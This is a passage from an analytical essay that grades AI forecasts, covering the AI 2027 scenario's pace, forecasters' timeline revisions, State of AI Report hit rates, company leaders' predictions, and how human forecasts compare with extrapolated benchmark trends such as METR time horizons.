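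He also forecast $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 and suspects this was too high. Reaching it would require revenue to grow 7.4-fold in a year, and to more than double between August and December. If revenue falls well short, he will have gone from underestimating progress on benchmarks to overestimating revenue. None of the questions he clearly answered after the correction has resolved, so his claim to have improved is plausible but untested.

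### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded their scenario

*AI 2027* describes step by step how AI could take over its own development during 2027. Its authors grade the scenario by comparing its pace with that of real progress. For example, if the scenario has AI reaching a benchmark score after ten months and it takes just over fifteen, progress on that benchmark is at 65% of the predicted pace.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress overall had moved at about 65% of the pace its scenario predicted. It averaged the results by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average of all 15 would have been 75%, and the median 84%. Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were accurate, including AI agents that were impressive but unreliable. The project had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its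 rivals, but judged the real lead to be two months at most.

Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the *AI 2027* authors' own estimate, AI's effect on the speed of software research was only 17% of what they had predicted. One reply was that revenue, which had been at 80%, had since overtaken the scenario. Todd's figures support this. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

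By August the AI Futures Project estimated the pace at 70% to 90%. It had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, so the two estimates don't cover the same questions.

The scenario showed the course the authors considered most likely, which was faster than their medians, so a pace below 100% doesn't mean that progress was slower than they expected. Newspapers that compared the scenario's date of 2027 with later medians exaggerated how far the authors had changed their minds, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The table shows how two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, changed their median dates for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

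| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his date 29 years earlier in five recorded revisions, each to an earlier date. He had at first assumed that people interested in AI safety were biased towards early dates. He made the first revision because his forecasts for MATH and MMLU had been far too low. As with Metaculus's date for AGI, so many revisions in one direction suggest that he was slow to absorb the evidence.

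Both men then pushed their forecasts to later dates during 2025. Lifland cited corrections to the group's model and "downlift", presumably METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced programmers down. Kokotajlo thought progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. His August revision followed a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research.

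Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, down from about 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. But he had seen reasonable arguments for a much bigger acceleration, with time horizons of perhaps 8 hours by August, and that hadn't happened.

A later estimate, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), puts the doubling time for 2025 at about three and a half months. If that is right, Kokotajlo and Lifland were still pushing their dates back in November while growth was getting faster, which makes the move look worse.

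### Sound updating or overcorrection?

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of 5.5, and Lifland thought they were doubling every 4.5.

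Part of Kokotajlo's revision came from a judgement about how good AI has to be, which no benchmark has tested, rather than from measured speed. After seeing Opus 4.6, he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At four months per doubling, the cut brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his whole revision.

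In August the forecasters again moved their dates slightly earlier. Kokotajlo became more confident because three methods, based on time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, gave almost the same date for an automated coder. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the project acknowledged that its members might unconsciously have picked values that confirmed their views.

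Less than three months later, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4%.

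All of the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029. The authors also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

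Their model gave this result a probability of less than 4%, so it justifies a large revision if the result is right. But METR's estimate was very uncertain. If Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times its historical rate, AI's contribution to the acceleration would be a factor of about 1.2, a much smaller surprise. The forecasters checked their conclusion with several simpler methods, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Most of those methods extend Anthropic's recent progress, so those would all be wrong if that progress turned out to be a temporary burst.

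In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought some people reacting to METR's report were going too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%. He also thought many people were only now making revisions they should have made months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal progress.

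The second criticism fits the record better so far. Kokotajlo's latest forecast for AI that outperforms top experts is close to the 2028 he gave in April 2025, so he would hold about the same view today if he had ignored everything in between. The 2025 revisions look like an overreaction to one disappointing stretch, but those of April 2026 look sensible because several measures had moved in the same direction. November's revision may be an overcorrection, and the end of 2027 should be a good test. Since August, however, the forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, nobody will be able to score the new dates.

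Cotra (2026) responded to the same report in November, concluding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In January she had given a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, which several forecasters told her was rather high. Dramatic acceleration is well short of full automation, so her forecast could still be well judged even if nothing more happens by 31 December.

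### Eight years of the State of AI Report

Since 2018, the *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has ended with predictions for the next twelve months, which its authors grade the following year. State of AI Report (2026) gives a total of 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The following record groups the individual grades in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) by the year of the prediction.

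| Year made | Hits | Partial | Misses | Score with half credit for partials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 69% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 61% |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 45% |

The predictions scored 58% over the first four years and 56% over the last four, so there is no sign of improvement. The score fell in 2025 mostly because partial hits replaced full ones, and with ten predictions a year, the drop could easily be chance.

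The authors sometimes graded their predictions generously. In 2021 they predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the record of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They counted this as a hit, although the best candidate reached only 89.53% and used about a fifth of the parameters. They also counted their prediction of the first model with 10 trillion parameters as a hit because Microsoft had demonstrated a way to train models that large.

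The predictions have no probabilities attached, so their hit rate can't show whether the authors were well calibrated. The authors could also raise the hit rate by choosing safer predictions. Two of the predictions that came true were that no company would seriously challenge Nvidia and that global AI governance would make limited progress.

The format also hides underestimates. Most of the predictions are that something will happen within a year, and a prediction like that can fail only if events are slower or smaller than expected. None of the ten predictions from 2025 was about mathematics, where AI surprised forecasters most, so failing to foresee that surprise did not lower the score.

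### What company leaders said, and when it came true

The heads of AI companies have inside information and a reason to impress investors, so they are the most likely to overestimate future progress. Four of their predictions with dates are specific enough to check.

| Claim | Made | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic: AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Late, but true at Anthropic by September 2026 |
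| Sam Altman, OpenAI: "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Disputed |
| Elon Musk, xAI: AI will probably be smarter than any single human | March 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI systems will emerge" | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |

Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the 90% claim as missed, and it did miss its deadline. But Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions that September, so the company reached that level at most a year after the deadline. Amodei didn't limit the prediction to Anthropic, and the share across the whole software industry is presumably lower.

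Todd concludes that company leaders were the main group to expect too much, but only by a little. He suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to eighteen months. September 2026 was eighteen months after Amodei's prediction, at the very end of that range.

The verdict on Altman's claim depends heavily on who grades it. AI Forecast Ledger calls it a miss, but *AI 2027* made a similar prediction for 2025, that coding AIs would work more like employees, and its authors graded that as fairly accurate. By September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in over $500 million a year. Altman's claim is also hard to call wrong whatever the outcome, because he said only that this "may" happen.

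Anthropic's claim about powerful AI is the most ambitious of the four. In a submission to the US government, the company described systems whose intellectual abilities would match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* described Anthropic as the only AI company known to have an official date for AGI, and was sceptical of that date. AI has since reached Nobel level in mathematics, but reaching it in most disciplines is much harder, and the early 2027 deadline is only months away.

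Four claims can't show how accurate company leaders are in general, because people remember the boldest ones. AI Forecast Ledger openly collects "the loudest" predictions and has settled only five, four as misses. One miss was AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. The ledger counted it as a miss because the number of radiologists grew, but that doesn't show whether the software could read scans better than they could.

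Its eleven entries leave out a forecast that had the opposite outcome. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics, according to Todd. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

Forecasters with poor results have less reason to publish their own scores, so the published scores may be better than is typical. Three members of the AI Futures Project came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in AI Digest's first survey, but the AI Futures Project named only staff who had agreed to share their names with their forecasts. Lifland stayed anonymous because he helped decide the outcomes and the scoring.

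### Does skill on capabilities carry over to politics?

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations on technical questions, and that politics, economics and culture will increasingly determine what happens with AI. Forecasters could predict capabilities by extending a straight line on a logarithmic graph and trusting the result even when it seemed strange. They have no such line for predicting how Democrats will think about AI risk, or whether the United States and China will negotiate.

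Nardo's main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Kokotajlo correctly expected language models to become chatbots, then to reason in written notes, then to work as agents, and he was right about the scale of the largest training run in 2024. But he also expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided into ideological camps, and AI that changed people's political opinions. He has acknowledged that he was largely wrong about the propaganda and the persuasion.

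*AI 2027* has a similar pattern. It predicted that China would bring its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but the companies still compete with one another. Its biggest measured error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI. Cotra and the typical AI Digest respondent also overestimated public concern, perhaps because people who follow AI closely assume that everyone else soon will.

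Nardo's evidence comes mostly from one forecaster, whose predictions can be sorted into technical and political ones in different ways. The *State of AI Report* offers a rough independent check because it labels each of its predictions by subject. Of its 18 research predictions, 10 were full hits (56%), compared with 5 of its 14 on policy and geopolitics (36%). That supports Nardo, but the gap is little more than one standard error, and it shrinks to 64% against 54% if partial hits get half credit. One of the five political hits was a prediction that a laboratory in China would make a research breakthrough, which is at least as much technical as political.

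Nardo also points out that *AI 2027* is less definite than *What 2026 Looks Like*, even though a team spent months on it and looked only about two years ahead. Kokotajlo wrote the earlier scenario alone over a weekend and looked five years ahead. Nardo thinks *AI 2027* is less definite because politics has become more important. The change could equally be a sign of better forecasting, since giving a range of dates is more honest than describing a single future. But the AI Futures Project's model does leave out political decisions, and its dates now assume that nobody chooses to slow AI down.

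## Whether forecasters did better than extending a trend line

If forecasters could predict AI's capabilities by extending a straight line, as Nardo suggests, a good score is weak evidence of judgement. A better score in the next round may show only that progress had become more regular. To check, an analyst can work out what a fixed rule would have forecast from the same data on the same date, then compare the errors:

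$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{forecaster's error}}{\text{rule's error}}$$

As with Manifold's skill scores, 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than the rule.

The crudest forecasting rule is to assume the record won't change. In the 2021 contest, that rule would have missed the MATH result by 43.4 points. Hypermind's contestants missed it by 37.6, so their skill, the fraction by which they reduced the rule's error, was only 0.13. In 2022, the rule's error on MATH was 19.3 points and theirs was 5.5, a skill of 0.72, though their skill on MMLU was only 0.26. In 2025, AI Digest's respondents reached 0.57 on Cybench and 0.74 on OSWorld. These are different people and different benchmarks, but forecasters went from barely beating "no change" to beating it comfortably.

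A forecast of "no change" is easy to beat because a record can only rise. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares several rules for predicting benchmark results. For yearly forecasts, repeating the last score gave an average error about a third lower than using the mean of all past scores. For monthly forecasts, the error was about a fifth lower. On monthly data, all five more elaborate methods, including linear extrapolation, did better than repeating the last score. A fair test of human forecasters therefore needs to compare them with a rule that includes a trend.

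### Extending a line in log odds

A straight line through percentages eventually passes 100%. Forecasters avoid this by drawing the line in log odds:

1. Convert each record score *p* to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
2. Fit a straight line, *a* + *bt*, to the log odds over time *t*.
3. Extend the line to the target date and convert back with *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(a+bt)</sup>).

Suppose the best system solves 10% of a benchmark's problems one January and 25% the next. The log odds of solving a problem rise from −2.20 to −1.10, a slope of 1.10 a year, which means the odds triple every year. The table extends that line in both directions.

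| Year | Log odds | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.39 | 1.2% | |
| 2 | −3.30 | 3.6% | 2.4 |
| 3 | −2.20 | 10% | 6.4 |
| 4 | −1.10 | 25% | 15 |
| 5 | 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 75% | 25 |
| 7 | 2.20 | 90% | 15 |
| 8 | 3.30 | 96.4% | 6.4 |

Progress is perfectly steady in log odds, but in percentages it looks slow, then fast, then slow again. A small step in log odds changes a score *p* by roughly *p*(1 − *p*) times the step. That multiplier is 0.25 at a score of 50% but only about 0.01 at 1% or 99%.

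Changes in forecast errors from year to year don't necessarily show that forecasters have learned. Someone who always expects next year's gain in points to equal this year's would have errors of about +9, +10, 0, −10 and −9 from year 4 to year 8, where a positive error means the forecast was too low. These errors look like an underestimate, a correction and then an overcorrection, but the forecaster used the same mistaken method every year.

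The method also needs a ceiling for scores, which may be below 100% if some of a benchmark's questions are faulty. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to record scores and estimates ceilings of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. For the programming benchmark HumanEval, the best-fitting curve has an impossible ceiling of 104%. The MMLU curve is based on only seven data points and fits them barely better than a straight line does.

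For a quantity with no maximum, such as METR's time horizon, the usual rule is steady doubling. The forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of the quantity, which amounts to

$$y(t)=y_0\cdot 2^{t/d}$$

where *d* is the doubling time. A time horizon of one hour that doubles every seven months reaches 3.3 hours after a year and 10.8 hours after two. If it doubles every four months, it reaches 8 hours and then 64. After two years the forecasts differ by a factor of six, so most of the forecaster's skill lies in choosing the doubling time.

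### How well such rules have worked

David Owen's 2024 study, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, related the computing power used in training to scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Owen could predict the overall score but not the scores on individual tasks. One would expect this if tasks have quirks that average out in the overall score.

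Pimpale and colleagues tested six rules for predicting benchmark scores, using 38 language models and six benchmarks. Two rules predicted a score directly from a model's release date or its training compute. The other four first predicted a measure of the model's general ability, then converted it into a benchmark score with an S-curve. That measure was either the model's Elo rating, which is based on which of two models' answers people prefer, or a single number summarising its results across benchmarks.

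Each rule was fitted to older models and tested on newer ones. The rule that used release date to predict a summary number, and then used that number to predict the score, had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points for leading models. The error was 9.5 points with Elo in place of the summary number, and 12.5 points with release date alone. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

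The paper also made such forecasts, using Elo because ratings were available for almost all leading models. It appeared in February 2025, weeks after AI Digest's first survey closed, so its forecasts can be compared with those of people who had nearly the same information. The low forecasts assume simple agent software, and the high ones extend the best publicly reported scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple software and 62.2% with the best. The outcomes are those Epoch AI reported for the end of 2025.

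| Benchmark | Rule, simple software | Rule, best reported scores | AI Digest median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On both of the first two benchmarks, the better version of the rule was slightly closer to the actual result than the forecasters were. Progress was about three months behind the rule's curve on SWE-bench Verified and about six months ahead of it on Cybench.

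People did far better than the rule on RE-Bench, but the comparison favored them because the rule extended scores from runs in which METR had made little effort to get the best out of each model. With this rule, Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to reach a score of 1, the level of a human expert, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI passed that score about a year before the central date. The researchers had warned that the limited effort might make this forecast too low, and that reasoning models, which spend more computing power on each answer, might make all their forecasts too low.

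### The trend changed in 2024

Extending a trend line gives poor forecasts when the rate of progress changes, and several measures suggest that AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a smaller speedup in METR's time horizons, which began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

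METR originally estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It noted that the pace might have quickened to a doubling every three to five months in 2024, but it had only six data points. In early 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates from the revised tasks that time horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every three and a half months. Newsroom America puts the doubling time before METR's November 2026 update at four months. That update found that exponential growth had continued.

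Even someone who knew the old trend perfectly would therefore have forecast too little progress. The table shows the results of applying each of Epoch's two growth rates, in hindsight, to the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the start of each year.

| Year | Record at start | Forecast at 8 points a year | Forecast at 15 points a year | Record at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 142.3 | 150.3 | 157.3 | 154.0 |
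| 2026 | 154.0 | 162.0 | 169.0 | 174 by November |

The old trend was about 4 points too low for 2025 and is at least 12 points too low for 2026. The faster trend was too high for 2025 but is too low for 2026. Todd blames some of his underestimates on forecasting halfway between the old pace and the new one. On this index, that method would have given 153.8 for 2025, which is almost exactly right, but it would have been far too low for 2026.

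METR's time horizons also grew faster than the trend line. The record was 4 hours 49 minutes when Cotra made her forecasts in January 2026, and doubling every seven months would have taken it to 15.8 hours by December. It had reached roughly 17 hours by April, according to the website Globaia, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Progress may have accelerated again since the speed-up in 2024. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. The baseline is progress from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026), so the doubling comes on top of the 2024 speed-up. The estimate is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The highest Epoch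 Capabilities Index score among publicly released models rose by 20 points in the year to November 2026, about a third faster than the post-2024 trend. That is at the low end of METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, but METR's estimate included unreleased models.

### How solid is the acceleration?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful test so far. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It measured how well each predicted the following six months, then added another data point and repeated this. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics index, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

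The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't trained their models for. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models were released, so its analysis could easily have missed a change.

The three measures that sped up all lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so companies can train models by automatic trial and error. So they aren't independent confirmations of a general speed-up. METR's November update included tasks that need more judgement, and the models did worse on these. AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

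Part of the acceleration also comes from changes in measurement. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven AI systems on the old and new versions of METR's tasks. On a logarithmic scale, differences between systems were about 1.2 times as large on the new version. That alone would shorten a seven-month doubling time to about 5.8 months, still well above four months. With only seven systems, the uncertainty ranges from almost no effect to a doubling time of about five months.

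Another possible distortion comes from tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, which Nguyen and Fithian found almost equally hard for AI. A small gain in ability could therefore carry a model through that whole range and look like a leap. But when Nguyen and Fithian estimated the models' abilities without converting them into human working time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's. The similar difficulty of these tasks probably explains little of the acceleration, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility, which nobody outside METR can test, that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and the true doubling time would differ from the estimate.

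The early data in the Epoch index are doubtful. The old rate of 8 points a year depends on models from December 2021, and Epoch advises caution with scores from before 2023. Measured from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 instead, the record score rose by only about 4 points a year until April 2024. The size of the acceleration is therefore uncertain, but using the later starting point would make it larger.

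The timing and cause of the acceleration are also uncertain. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, another forum post, puts the start of faster growth in time horizons in February or March 2024. OpenAI did not release o1-preview, the first model with built-in step-by-step reasoning, until that September, and several models without such reasoning were already on the faster trend. Epoch AI's method for finding such changes looks for a single breakpoint, though its *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

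Whether the faster pace is likely to last depends partly on its cause. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of companies' computing power. The Epoch index does not show a slowdown yet.

Forecasters could not safely assume ever-faster growth either. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. A reader replied that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* required 4 hours by the end of that year. The highest figure METR published before May 2026 was 1.5 hours, and the record that May was 3.1 hours, still below 4.

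### People against the line

Forecasters most clearly beat the trend line with their summer 2022 forecasts for June 2023. The record score on MATH had risen from 6.9% to 50.3% in 15 months. Extending that trend to June 2023 gives 89% if the line is straight in log odds and 85% if it is straight in percentages. The actual record was 69.6%, much closer to the forecasts of 64.1% from Hypermind and 74% from the Metaculus community. Steinhardt's group had allowed for a slowdown, which a line fitted to the first big jump can't reflect.

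On MMLU, whether forecasters did better than a trend line depends on how one draws the line. The record rose from 60% to 67.5% between December 2021 and March 2022, then stayed there until June. A log-odds line through the two records gives 91% for June 2023, and counting the three months without a new record lowers this to 80%. The actual result was 86.4%. Both lines came closer than Hypermind's forecast of 72.5%. Metaculus's forecast of about 82% was closer than the second line and roughly as close as the first.

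On FrontierMath, an analyst who picks the starting point after seeing the result can also make a trend line look accurate or mediocre. When AI Digest's first survey closed in January 2025, the record had risen from 2% to 24% in about a month, and extending that trend would have put it near 100% within a few months. The survey's median forecast of 40% was almost exactly right. A year later, a trend line was more useful. A line from the original 2% to 40.7% gives about 95% for the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% by September. But a line starting from o3's 18.7%, which Epoch measured itself, gives only 67%.

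By 2026 some forecasters were extending the trend line to make their forecasts, so those forecasts contain little human judgement to compare with it. Cotra based her 2026 medians for the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's 50% time horizon on past trends. She was right to adjust her time horizon forecast upward, but the adjustment was probably too small.

LEAP's experts seem to have been closer to the old trend. Their median for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 matched a doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours, the highest figure METR had published when their survey opened in April. Doubling every four months instead gives 6.4 hours. The four-month estimate had been public for months, so if the outcome is near 6 hours, extending the recent trend from the latest data will have been more accurate than the panel's median.

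If the leading AI companies' revenue grew 4.75 times in 2026, as it did in 2025, it would reach about $144 billion at the end of the year. Cotra forecast $110 billion and Todd forecast $225 billion, but the result is not yet known.

### Comparisons that are still missing

Nobody seems to have fixed one rule for extending trends in advance, applied it on the opening day of successive rounds and compared its errors with those of the forecasters' median predictions. AI Digest's two surveys would be a good place to start. Pimpale and colleagues have published their code, so somebody could rerun their method using only the data available in January 2026 and compare its forecasts with that year's median predictions for the benchmarks that both cover. LEAP would allow a stricter test, because its organisers could apply the rule to the same past figures they showed the panelists.

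Comparisons between people and trend lines have so far covered only central forecasts. Pimpale's 95% interval for when AI would reach expert level on RE-Bench spans almost eight years, and a range that wide is likely to contain the right date but isn't very useful. Scoring the whole distribution would show whether people give better ranges than a fitted curve, even when their medians are no closer. Testing whether people improve on a trend line when they see it before answering would require a randomised experiment in which only half the forecasters receive the trend-line forecast. No AI forecasting programme appears to have published one.
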